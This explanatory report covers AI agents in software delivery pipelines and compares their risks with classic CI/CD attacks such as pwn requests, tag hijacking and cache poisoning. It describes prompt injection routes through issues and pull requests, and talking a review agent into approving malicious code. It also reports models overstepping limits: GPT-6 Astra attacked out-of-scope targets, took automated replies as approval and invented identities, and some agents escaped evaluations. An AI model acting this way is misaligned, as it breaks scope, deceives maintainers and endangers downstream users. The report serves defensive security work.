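# Deploying AI agents in software delivery pipelines: safety frameworks and how they compare with ordinary CI/CD security

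## Delivery pipelines and the agents that work in them

A CI/CD pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases software each time its code changes. CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery (or deployment), in which developers merge small changes often and automation handles the repetitive work that follows. Pipelines traditionally run fixed commands that a maintainer wrote beforehand, but software teams now also put AI agents in them. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or the interface of a code-hosting site, that chooses its own steps to complete a stated task. It may read a bug report from a stranger, look through the code and post an answer while holding credentials that belong to the project.

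Making such an agent safe is partly an old problem, because attackers targeted pipelines before agents worked in them. The defences are well understood but unevenly applied. How well they protect a pipeline that runs an agent depends on what the pipeline holds, who can start it, and what changes when a model chooses the steps. The terms below come from GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. Other services have similar parts under different names.

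### One change, from proposal to release

The rest of this report uses an invented example, an open-source payments library that online shops install to accept card payments. An outside developer notices that the library rounds yen amounts incorrectly. She has no write access to the project's repository (the store of its code and history), so she fixes the bug in her own copy, called a fork, and asks the maintainers to accept the change. Her request is a fork pull request, a code change proposed by someone who cannot write to the repository.

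Opening the pull request is an event that triggers, or starts, a workflow. GitHub defines a workflow as a configurable automated process, and a settings file in the repository specifies it. A workflow consists of jobs, and each job consists of steps that normally run in order. A step is either a script or an "action", a reusable component that often comes from another project. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub supplies freshly created virtual machines as runners, but a project can also host its own.

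For the yen fix, one job builds the library and another runs its tests. Two kinds of storage carry files from one run or job to the next. A cache keeps files that are slow to fetch again, typically the packages the library depends on. An artifact is a file that a job saves as its result, such as a built package or a test report, for a later job or a person to use. Both let one job influence another that may have more power. Scientific Python, a community that publishes guidance for maintainers of scientific packages, advises against caching in release jobs because an attacker can poison the cache from somewhere unrelated.

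Next a maintainer reads the change, approves it and merges it. A release workflow then rebuilds the package and uploads it to a public registry such as PyPI, from which Python programmers install packages. The upload requires the library's PyPI token, a token being a credential that grants a defined set of permissions. The PyPI token is also a secret, which is any credential that a project stores for its pipeline. GitHub also issues each job its own token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which lets the job read the repository's code, post comments or push changes, depending on the token's permissions.

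### Why attackers go after pipelines

Attackers target the pipeline mainly for its publishing token. Whoever steals the token can release a malicious version of the payments library under the library's own name, and the shops that update will install it. In April 2026, GitHub described how these attacks usually unfold, according to @IT's *「もう開発者はシークレットを使うな」 GitHubが「今日できる」4つのセキュリティ対策を紹介* (2026). Many start with a compromised GitHub Actions workflow. The attackers take its secrets, publish malicious packages from machines they control, and use the stolen credentials to get into further projects.

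In September 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that attackers had altered workflows in a wide variety of repositories to send stored PyPI tokens to outside servers. The attackers obtained some tokens, but PyPI found no sign that they had used them on its platform, and it invalidated the affected tokens.

The Trivy case of March 2026 was worse. Trivy is a security scanner that many projects run inside their pipelines. Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* describes how an attacker with compromised credentials published a malicious release of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on its GitHub action. A tag is a movable name for a version of the code, so pipelines that requested the same version as before received the attacker's code. The malicious code ran before the real scan, which then proceeded as usual, so every affected run looked normal. The blog post *GitHub Actions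 is a trap* (2026) points out that LiteLLM, a Python library, ran Trivy in the same pipeline from which it published to PyPI. Keys stolen from one project could thus give the attacker access to the keys of another project that installed its software, and so on.

### Code from strangers and the two pull-request triggers

The basic trust rule in ordinary pipeline security is that code from strangers must not run where secrets are available. This rule is awkward to follow because running strangers' code is a large part of a pipeline's purpose. Testing a stranger's fix requires executing it, and even building it may execute a script that the stranger wrote.

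GitHub offers two triggers for this situation, which respond to the same events but differ in whose code runs and with what credentials. The table follows GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, except for the usual write rights in the last row, which come from the Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*.

| | `pull_request`, from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
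|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The pull request's merge commit, which the contributor controls | The project's default branch |
| Code that the job fetches by default | The same merge commit | The default branch |
| Stored secrets | Withheld | Available |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Read-only | Usually able to write |

Each column makes sense on its own. The contributor controls even the workflow file under `pull_request`, so GitHub leaves almost nothing of value on the runner. Under `pull_request_target`, only the project's own code runs, so GitHub can provide the secrets and a token with write access. This suits jobs such as labeling a pull request from a fork, which needs write permission but not the contributor's code.

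A workflow becomes dangerous when it runs a contributor's code with access to the project's secrets. Suppose the payments library's tests need a password for a private package registry. The maintainer uses `pull_request_target` to give the job access to the password, then configures the job to fetch the contributor's code instead of the default branch so that it can test that code. Fetching the code is harmless by itself, but the next step, `make test`, runs commands from a file in the pull request, and those commands can access the project's secrets and token. Security people call this a "pwn request". The attacker only needs to be able to open a pull request, and the hostile commands can also be in a build script, a configuration file or a dependency.

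GitHub has known about the pattern for years and warned against it in 2021. *GitHub Actions is a trap* nevertheless puts the same trigger near the start of the Trivy affair. GitHub has since tightened the defaults in stages:

- From 8 December 2025, under GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the trigger always takes its workflow from the default branch. Before that, an outdated and vulnerable workflow on some older branch could still run.
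- In June 2026 GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its standard action for fetching code, which refuses the common ways of pulling a fork's code into a privileged run.
- For 2 December 2026, GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces a default block on the trigger in all public repositories, unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private and internal repositories stay as they are.

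These changes address the best-known form of the mistake but leave others open. The new fetching action does not stop a script from downloading the fork's code directly with `git`, and it does not cover pwn requests that start from other events, such as a comment on an issue. In November 2026, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation warned that several GitHub triggers let any outsider start a workflow that may be able to read the project's secrets. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reproduced their warning. Comments and issues can also start agents, so blocking one trigger will not be enough to secure them.

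A pipeline can safely test a contributor's code and still perform privileged actions by splitting the work between two workflows. GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research group, describes a first workflow that handles the contributor's code without access to secrets, and a second, privileged workflow that starts only after the first has finished. The first can save its results in an artifact, and the second can act on them, for instance by posting a comment. The privileged workflow has to treat the artifact as untrusted data, because the contributor's code may have written it, and executing its contents would defeat the purpose of the split.

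### A script, a bot and an agent label the same issue

In the pipeline described so far, someone decided every step in advance. Labeling a new issue is a small task that illustrates what an agent changes. Suppose a user of the payments library opens an issue, which is a public bug report or request, titled "Checkout fails for yen". It should get the labels "bug" and "currency".

A script can label the issue with a few lines in a workflow file. It searches the title for words on a list and adds the label that goes with each match. The maintainer decided every step when she wrote the file. If "fails" is missing from her list, the issue gets no "bug" label until she edits the list.

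A bot follows written rules, much as a script does, but acts under its own account. Its developers wrote the rules, perhaps for many projects at once, and the maintainer picks settings. No language model takes part. Such accounts are common on GitHub. The rules that GitHub (2026) introduced for restricting who may start workflows list individual users, GitHub Apps, Copilot (GitHub's AI assistant) and Dependabot (its bot for updating dependencies) as separate kinds of actor.

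An agent gets a goal, such as "choose suitable labels for this issue", and the model decides how to reach it. It might label the issue from the title alone. With the right tools, it might also search old issues for duplicates, open the currency code and work out that the fault is in the rounding. Nobody specified those steps in advance, and a second run on the same issue could take different ones. This flexibility is useful because an issue worded "my Japanese customers can't pay" will probably get the right labels too, but the maintainer can no longer tell from the workflow file what will happen.

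OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent Codex had a labeller of this sort. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a simplified version in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. When someone opens an issue, the workflow pastes the title and body into a prompt, next to the maintainers' instruction to choose labels. The model returns a list, and a second job, an ordinary script, applies whatever the list contains. The workflow is set to let anyone start the agent, so a stranger's text can sit in the same prompt as the maintainers' instruction. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

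The borders between these categories are less clear than the labelling example suggests. Wang and colleagues sorted 1,033 GitHub actions that they had identified as possibly AI-assisted. They classed only 160 as agentic, meaning able to take actions such as editing files or running commands. Another 572 used a language model without such powers, typically just to return text, and 301 used no language model at all. The figures are approximate because a model did the sorting from each action's published description, but an action tagged "AI" clearly does not always contain an agent.

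Some systems deliberately combine fixed workflows with agents. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) describes programs in which code sets the order of the steps and when agents run, while the agents do the parts that need analysis or judgement. For someone assessing a deployment, the name of the category matters less than which steps the model can choose and what those steps can change.

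### What agents do in pipelines today

Much of the agents' work consists of tasks that maintainers put off. Mynavi News' *GitHub Agentic Workflowsを発表* (2026) lists GitHub's intended uses for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product in which the maintainer describes the desired result in ordinary prose and a coding agent works towards it inside GitHub Actions. The agent summarises and labels new issues, updates documentation when the code changes, proposes simplifications as pull requests, improves test coverage, investigates failed pipeline runs, and reports regularly on the state of the repository. GitHub released a technical preview in February 2026 and made the product generally available on 28 October.

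GitHub describes its agentic workflows as a complement to CI/CD. The fixed pipeline still builds and tests, while agents handle tasks that are hard to script. By default, the agent only reads and proposes changes, and a separate job applies them. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so much still depends on how each team configures its workflows.

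Agents also review pull requests and repair failing tests, and some work closer to the release itself. Wang and colleagues include release assistance among the tasks they saw. GitHub's example of a dynamic workflow is the investigation of a service incident, in which a program collects logs and separate agents analyse different systems. An agent that has diagnosed a faulty release already has much of the information it would need to decide whether to roll back to the previous version. Whether it should have the authority to do so is a separate question, and a mistake in that decision would do far more harm than a wrong label.

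Agents in delivery pipelines are well past the stage of a few experiments. For *GitInject*, a study that tests attacks on such agents in live pipelines, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's code in September 2026. They found roughly 30,300 workflow files that reference Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that reference OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that reference Google's Gemini CLI Action. One repository can have several of these files, some may never run, and the totals don't show how many let a stranger start the agent without a maintainer's approval. Wang and colleagues measured something different. They searched for workflows using any of the actions in their own collection and ended up with 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories.

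The invented payments library has three such agents. The triage agent starts whenever anyone opens an issue, and it can apply labels and post replies. The review agent starts on every pull request, including those from forks. It reads the proposed change, comments on it and can approve it. The deployment agent starts after a merge. It reads the test results and the list of changes, decides whether to publish a new version, and can roll back to the previous one if error reports pile up. Only the deployment agent holds the PyPI token. Strangers can't start it directly, but they wrote some of what it reads, including the yen fix, its description and the error reports that might prompt a rollback.

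## How an agent's risks differ from those of a script or bot

Strangers write much of what the payments library's three agents read. The library's scripts also read strangers' text, and attackers learned to exploit scripts long before pipelines included language models. Part of an agent's risk therefore predates agents, and defences that maintainers already know may cover that part. The comparison starts with script injection, the older attack most similar to an attack on an agent.

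### Steering an agent with ordinary language

In script injection, a workflow inserts untrusted text into a command and the runner executes the text as code. GitHub describes the simplest case as a user-controlled value going directly into the script of a workflow step. Suppose the payments library's labelling script puts the issue title into a command for the shell, the program that executes typed commands. GitHub inserts the title before the shell starts, so the shell receives a single piece of code with nothing to mark which part the maintainer wrote. A title such as "Checkout fails for yen" is harmless, but one with the right punctuation can end the maintainer's command and begin one of the attacker's.

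On 1 September 2026, an attacker posted 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments across 61 public repositories within about 45 minutes. The security company Radware found the posts, and *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays its findings from a report in The Register. Each post hid a shell command in an HTML comment. GitHub doesn't display these comments on the issue page, so a maintainer wouldn't see the command, but a workflow receives the raw text. The command collected the job's environment variables, where pipelines often keep tokens and other secrets, and tried to send them to the attacker's server.

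The targets included well-known projects such as Podman, MLflow and Trivy, but Radware found evidence that the command had run in only two cases. It couldn't establish whether the attacker had gained write access or changed any code. The true number may be higher, because Radware was working from run logs, but a small number is consistent with the attack, which works only if a workflow pastes the title directly into shell code. A maintainer can remove that flaw completely by passing the title in a quoted variable, which the shell always treats as data.

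A prompt has no equivalent of the quoted variable. The model receives both the maintainer's instructions and a stranger's issue as language, and it has to interpret both to do its job. Maintainers can add a warning such as "ignore prompt injection attempts", but Wang and colleagues don't count such warnings as a defence, because the same model reads the warning and the attack together. The attacker also doesn't need to know shell syntax, since an ordinary paragraph in any language the model understands may be enough.

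The security company Aikido documented the problem in pipelines in December 2025 under the name PromptPwnd. It described malicious issues, pull requests and commits that reached agents able to run shell commands or edit the repository, and that could cause leaked secrets or unauthorised changes. An injected issue was also the first step in the compromise of Cline, a coding tool. Wang and colleagues, who recount both cases, named this kind of flaw Agentic Workflow Injection in May 2026. In their definition, untrusted text from a GitHub event enters an agent's prompt or other input and influences the agent or a later part of the workflow under the workflow's authority. They assume the attacker is an ordinary GitHub user who can open issues, propose changes and comment, but has no control over the workflow files, the repository's settings or its secrets.

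### Two routes through an issue labeller

The Codex issue labeller contains both patterns that Wang and colleagues identify. In the first, Prompt-to-Agent, a stranger's text reaches the prompt of a model that has tools. Here, that text is the issue's title and body. Someone can write an issue that begins as a bug report and then gives the agent directions. If the model follows them, it acts with whatever tools and permissions the job gave it. The payments library's triage agent can apply labels and post replies, so an attacker could get it to answer the issue with a link to a fake update, which other users would see under the project's own name.

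Prompt-to-Script works even if the model has no tools. The labeller's second job uses a token with write access to apply the model's list of labels, so an attacker who influences the list influences what that job does. A wrong label can matter because some projects use a label to show that a maintainer has approved something, and other workflows check for that label before they run.

Google's official example for its Gemini CLI Action had a subtler version of the flaw. The workflow gave the model a batch of issues, and the model returned issue numbers with labels for each. A script then checked the labels, but not whether the issue numbers came from the batch. One malicious issue could change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw.

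GitHub's template for summarising new issues had a worse problem, because it pasted the model's one-paragraph summary into a shell command between quotation marks. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early, and the shell would then run the rest. An attacker could therefore write an issue that caused script injection through the model's summary. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary in a variable, but projects that had already copied the old version kept the flaw.

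### How many workflows have the flaw

Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 actions, the building blocks of workflows. Of these, 453 accept a prompt and 371 return model-written output that later steps can use, but only 21 let a project control who may call them. This slightly overstates the problem, because nearly a third of the actions don't use a language model and a few products account for much of the usage. Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action, which both have such controls, account for roughly 43% of the workflows in the study. But a control only helps if the project keeps it switched on, and the Codex labeller let anyone start the agent.

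They then built TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files and traces how a stranger's text can move from an issue into a prompt, then into the model's output, and then into a command.

| Stage of the search | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Use at least one of the AI-assisted actions | 13,392 |
| Contain a path from a stranger's text through a prompt to a tool or command | 881 |
| Have no effective check on who can start that path | 519 |
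| Exploitable, on manual review | 496 |
| Previously unknown | 343 |

About 3.7% of the workflows had an exploitable flaw. The attacker's text came from an issue's title or body in 429 of the 496 cases. Prompt-to-Script occurred in 419 cases and Prompt-to-Agent in 103, with some workflows containing both. In 391 cases the path led to a write operation on GitHub, such as editing an issue, and in 307 it led to a shell command or another tool.

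The 496 cases are exploitable under the study's threat model. Wang and colleagues confirmed them by reading the workflows, and their program assumes that text in a prompt can shape whatever the model returns. It doesn't measure how often a particular model would follow an attacker's instructions. Some of the cases may therefore be hard to exploit in practice, because the model doesn't follow those instructions or because the workflow no longer runs. The count also misses some flaws. The team checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and 13 were real.

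Wang and colleagues had difficulty notifying the maintainers. They selected 187 of the unknown cases, all in repositories with GitHub stars or a record of a successful run. For 102 of these, the project had no private way to report a vulnerability, so they first asked for one without giving details. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. OpenAI had acknowledged the report about the Codex labeller.

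### Talking a reviewer out of a finding

An attack on the payments library's review agent can succeed even when every component works as designed. Suppose a pull request makes the library send a copy of each card number to an outside address, and the agent detects this. The attacker has written in the description that the address belongs to a fraud-detection service the maintainers approved last month. If the agent accepts this explanation, it approves the change. It has used only a permission it was supposed to have, and no credential has left the runner.

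This differs from the injections above because the description contains a false claim rather than an instruction. Even a model that never followed instructions in a pull request would still have to weigh the description's claims, since that is part of reviewing. Restricting network access or hiding secrets doesn't help either, because the attacker wants the approval, which the agent gives through the normal channel.

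Scripted checks are harder to get around in this way, because a test suite's result depends on what the code does, not on its description. In a credential-stealing campaign that began on 10 November 2026, which Aikido named wfx-loot, the attacker's script forged passing status checks to get past a repository's branch protection, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). The attacker first needed stolen credentials with write access to do that, whereas a stranger needs only the right to open a pull request to target an agent that can approve changes.

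People fall for false claims as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a simulation in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model made up several identities, submitted harmless contributions first, and posted supporting comments from the other accounts until the reviewer approved the code. In some of these comments, it argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the problem.

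The same tactics can work on a human maintainer, but an attacker can practise on an agent. Anyone with access to the same model can try fifty explanations in private and submit the one that worked best. That explanation may then work on every project that uses the model with a similar prompt. The owners of a review agent have to measure how easily it can be persuaded.

### Exceeding the task with no attacker present

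AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security test, and the agent attacked an open-source project that was out of scope. Neither the operator nor an attacker had told it to do this. A script has no close counterpart to such an uninstructed action. A bug can make a script delete the wrong files, but the script does so with a command that somebody wrote.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in an isolated environment with no internet access. It switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity. According to Punto Informatico, the model proposed the unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI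 considers the result's main weakness to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. It says only that the model could "possibly" attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The 29.2% figure is of little use for predicting how often a labelling agent will misbehave, because the model was already doing offensive security work, it was stuck, and its filters were off. For pipelines, it matters more that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The new instructions did not remove the model's means of attacking other targets.

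GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Automated replies are common in pipelines. If the payments library's deployment agent posts a comment asking whether to roll back a release, and a bot answers with its standard acknowledgement, the agent could go ahead as though a maintainer had agreed.

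Agents have also exceeded their limits on live systems. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that they had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security also reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. None of these agents was doing pipeline work such as labelling issues or publishing packages, but the incidents show that agents can behave this way even when they don't suspect that their environment is simulated.

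Models are also becoming more capable of causing damage when they stray. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder test that AISI reported in December 2026. Given an objective and no further guidance, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra each took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were assigned to attack, so the test measured their skill but not their obedience. The result is also limited because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

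Giving an agent unnecessary permissions is riskier than giving them to a script. If the payments library's labelling script holds a token that can also push code, the extra permission goes unused unless an attacker exploits it. An agent with the same token may push code without an attacker's involvement, for example to fix a rounding bug reported in an issue it was only asked to label.

### The same input, different actions

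AISI's percentages also show how much an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in fewer than a third of its runs, so someone who watched only one run would probably have seen no completed attack and might have called the model safe.

Some arithmetic shows how misleading a few clean runs can be. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all look fine is

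$$(1-p)^n.$$

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3%, ten runs would show no problem about 52% of the time. A tester would need 47 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, whereas one run is normally enough to reveal a fault in a script with a fixed input and environment. For a fault that appears in 1% of an agent's runs, the tester would need 299.

The variation also helps attackers, because they can keep trying. If a hidden instruction works on the triage agent only 2% of the time, someone who opens 50 issues has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts can work against scripts too. In an attack on the awesome-go repository in early 2026, the attacker refined the malicious code over 18 hours until it stole the job's token, as InfoQ (2026) reports. But that attacker was debugging code that would keep working once it was correct. An attack on an agent can fail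 once and succeed later, so a maintainer who replays an old attack and sees it fail can't conclude that the vulnerability is fixed.

### Volume and cost

Each run of an agent costs money, and strangers can start the payments library's triage agent by opening issues. If the September campaign had hit the library, every malicious issue would have started the agent, whether or not the hidden command worked. Limiting runs per account wouldn't have helped much, because the 83 posts came from 74 accounts, many of which the attacker had probably taken over from real developers.

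The cost of one run is also hard to predict, because the agent chooses how many steps to take. Labelling an issue should cost very little, but in AISI's network test, a median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), at a cost of $168. A median successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A pipeline agent that keeps retrying a failing test could approach these figures if nothing stops it.

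Agents also give maintainers more to read. The wfx-loot attacker opened probe pull requests in 61,764 repositories with the title "docs: dependency audit notes". In a project where agents propose documentation updates every week, another one looks routine. The added volume can also multiply mistakes in workflow files. UT Austin's *A free GitHub account was all it took* describes a misconfiguration called Cordyceps, which researchers found in thousands of repositories. It attributes the problem to developers copying workflow templates without fully understanding them, increasingly with help from AI assistants that reproduce the same insecure patterns.

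### Whether this is only the old mistake

A sceptical maintainer could say that most of this is familiar. Somebody gave untrusted input to a job with too many permissions, which pipeline security experts have warned against for years. On this view, it hardly matters whether the input passes through a shell or a language model, and removing the excess permissions would solve the problem.

The most effective attacks on pipelines in 2026 didn't need the victim to run an agent. Early in the year, an autonomous AI attacker called hackerbot-claw scanned public repositories for workflows with ordinary security mistakes. The Openwall (2026) advisory says it looked for privileged triggers such as `pull_request_target`, code from forks, unchecked text in shell scripts, and workflows that didn't check who had started them. The attacker got in through a branch name at Microsoft and a file name at Datadog,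 according to InfoQ. At Trivy it stole a token and deleted 178 releases. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

Such mistakes are also common. Datadog, which sells security products, found that 38% of organisations had a workflow that was open to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. An attacker with stolen credentials ran the wfx-loot malware in more than 1,800 repositories, and it sent their secrets back to the attacker. Documented cases of successful prompt injection against pipelines are rare by comparison.

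Even in the study of Agentic Workflow Injection, some evidence supports the sceptical view that an agent's risks are much like a script's. Of the 496 confirmed cases, 393 involve GitHub's `ai-inference`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer without an agent choosing any steps. GitHub's old summary template, which also calls `ai-inference`, accounts for 93 of the 519 reported flaws. Its dangerous step was ordinary script injection, and the usual fix removed it. Another 362 workflows were safe because of familiar access checks, such as allowing only people with write access to start the job.

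Her argument holds for the remedies against injection, with some adjustment. Removing secrets from a job works just as well when a model reads the untrusted text, but cleaning the text doesn't, because no quoting rule makes a sentence harmless to a model. Existing scanners also need changes. Wang and colleagues configured two established scanners, Argus and CodeQL, to recognise which inputs were prompts, and they caught 66 and 76 of the 496 cases respectively. Both stopped tracking the attacker's text once it entered the model, so they missed every Prompt-to-Script flaw. The comparison favours TaintAWI, which had supplied the list of cases. The older tools also had no rules for following a model's output, which suggests they could be extended rather than replaced.

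Her argument is weaker for the review agent. That agent's job is to read untrusted code and explanations, so the project can't withhold them. The project could follow the old rule exactly by denying the agent the power to approve, but then a maintainer would have to make the decision the agent was supposed to make for her.

An agent may take an uninstructed action without reading any untrusted input. The payments library's maintainers could ensure that only they can start its deployment agent and that the agent reads nothing a stranger wrote. The agent would still hold the PyPI token, which it needs to publish, and could still release a version nobody wanted released.

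## Ordinary controls to put in place first

The payments library's maintainers would need to pin its dependencies to specific versions, run jobs on clean machines, protect the main branch and keep publishing credentials from being stolen even if they removed all three agents from the pipeline. These controls work the same way with agents, but a missing one is more dangerous because an agent that reads text from untrusted sources gives attackers another way in. The damage from the 2026 attacks depended largely on which controls each project already had.

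### Pinning code to an exact commit

A workflow usually refers to a third-party action by a tag, which can be moved to different code. Pinning replaces the tag with a full commit hash, which Git computes from the commit's contents and history. Changed code has a different hash, so a pinned workflow keeps running the code that the workflow's maintainer chose. A lock file does the same for packages by recording the exact version and checksum of each one the build installs.

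On 18 May 2026, an attacker moved every tag of `actions-cool/issues-helper`, an action that automates work on issues, to malicious code. The technical blogger Robert reports that moving the 53 tags took less than 3 minutes and 16 seconds, and that 15 tags of a second action from the same organisation followed in 39 seconds. According to StepSecurity, which sells pipeline protection, the malicious code read the memory of the runner process that holds a job's decrypted secrets and sent what it found to an outside server. Any workflow that referred to the action by version tag ran this code the next time it started. The Hacker News reported that only workflows pinned to a known-good full commit hash were unaffected.

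The commit must be known to be good, because a hash fixes which code runs but doesn't show that the code is safe. The `actions-cool` tags pointed to an "imposter commit", which isn't part of the action's normal history. Such a commit may exist only in an attacker's fork and still be reachable under the original repository's name. The attacker who published a malicious release of Trivy in March used the same trick. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), which carries the maintainers' account, the attacker changed the release workflow to fetch its code with an imposter version of GitHub's standard action. A reviewer could easily mistake such a reference for a careful pin, so whoever adds or updates a pin has to check that the commit belongs to the action's own history.

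Pinning an action to a commit can also fail if that action calls another one by tag. Trivy's main action calls a second action, `setup-trivy`, and referred to it by tag until April 2025. Projects that had pinned the main action to a commit from before that change ran safe code that fetched the malicious `setup-trivy` during the attack.

GitHub also offers immutable releases, which are supposed to prevent changes to a version after publication. The Trivy advisory credits this feature with protecting tag 0.35.0, the only one of the main action's 77 tags that the attacker did not change. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Trivy's developer Aqua Security, gives the same reason in one passage, but in another it says the attacker left the tag alone because it already pointed to the code used to build the forgeries. The document adds that GitHub displayed an "Immutable"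 badge next to the poisoned tags, and it recommends relying on full commit hashes.

A pinned project doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates the pin. A bot such as Dependabot can propose the updates, and a maintainer can review each one before merging it.

All of this applies unchanged to a workflow that runs an agent, including the reference to the agent's own action. Plugins that the agent loads need separate treatment. But pins cover only what the workflow and lock files list, and an agent with a shell can install a package that appears in neither, which is how the attack on Cline could begin.

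### Fresh runners and separate caches

A job that runs on a fresh machine can't find files left by earlier jobs, and an attacker who takes over the job can't leave a program behind for the next one. GitHub-hosted runners start clean, but a self-hosted runner may keep files between jobs unless someone configures it otherwise.

Aqua Security found that on self-hosted runners, the malware in Trivy's actions searched more than 50 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On GitHub's runners, it instead searched the memory of the runner process, where it could find the current job's secrets. A fresh runner therefore limits what an attacker can reach, but it doesn't protect the secrets that the job itself receives.

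Caches weaken this isolation because they are meant to outlast the runner. On GitHub, all workflows that run on the default branch share a cache, and any of them can write to it, even if its workflow file never mentions caching. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* explains how an attacker can use this to get from a harmless-looking job to a release job. Nobody can overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, and since 20 November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. An attacker who controls one low-trust job can fill the cache with junk until the real entries are deleted, then save poisoned ones under the same names. The next release job that restores them runs the attacker's code with access to the publishing secrets.

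Giving the release job's cache entries different names doesn't help, because the attacker can choose any name. The simplest way to separate release jobs is to run them without a cache, which adds a few minutes to the build. A separate repository also works. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors had its own repository and publishing credentials, and the attack that exposed Cline's other credentials didn't reach them.

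The payments library's maintainers should make this change before they turn on its triage agent. The triage job doesn't have the PyPI token, but without separate caches, it may be able to influence the job that does.

### Protected branches and the hackerbot-claw campaign

Branch protection is a set of rules that the code-hosting site enforces even on accounts and tokens with write access. For example, a project can require every change to its main branch to go through an approved pull request, and can limit who may create or move tags. The rules work only if an attacker can't switch them off or approve the pull request.

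Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an autonomous attacker called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven projects. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, examined its pull requests and the resulting pipeline logs. Four of the attacker's five techniques were ordinary ways to make a pipeline run a stranger's code, and the fifth was prompt injection.

| Target | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Malicious code in a quality-check script | Code ran; attacker stole a token with write access |
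| Akri | Altered version script, started by a comment | Code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Command hidden in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Command hidden in a file name | Code ran; attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch |
| ambient-code/platform | False instructions for an AI reviewer | Model refused |
| Trivy | Altered setup step in a privileged workflow | Code ran; attacker took over the repository |
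| RustPython | Command hidden in a branch name | Shell began to run it, but decoding failed |

Sharma gives the number of successful attacks as four, five and six in different places. The evidence supports four definite cases, including Datadog, which later confirmed that the command had run. Microsoft's case is probable, and RustPython's is only partial.

Datadog's experience contradicts his further conclusion that the AI model's refusal was the only defence that held. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper confirm that the attacker ran code in a Datadog workflow whose token could write to the repository. But organisation-wide rules required pull requests for the main branch, restricted changes to tags and prevented workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The attacker could push a new branch with a harmless commit but couldn't alter the code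 that Datadog's users receive. The job also had no critical secrets to steal. According to Sharma, the token stolen at awesome-go, by contrast, would have let the attacker push commits and merge pull requests.

The attacker also sent two issues with prompt injections to a triage agent in another Datadog repository, and that model refused too. These refusals are encouraging but a poor basis for security. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. As a second defence, the ambient-code workflow limited the agent to a few commands for reading and commenting. Datadog reports that even a successful injection against its triage agent wouldn't have given the attacker sensitive secrets or a way to put code in the repository.

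### Short-lived credentials and the stolen Trivy token

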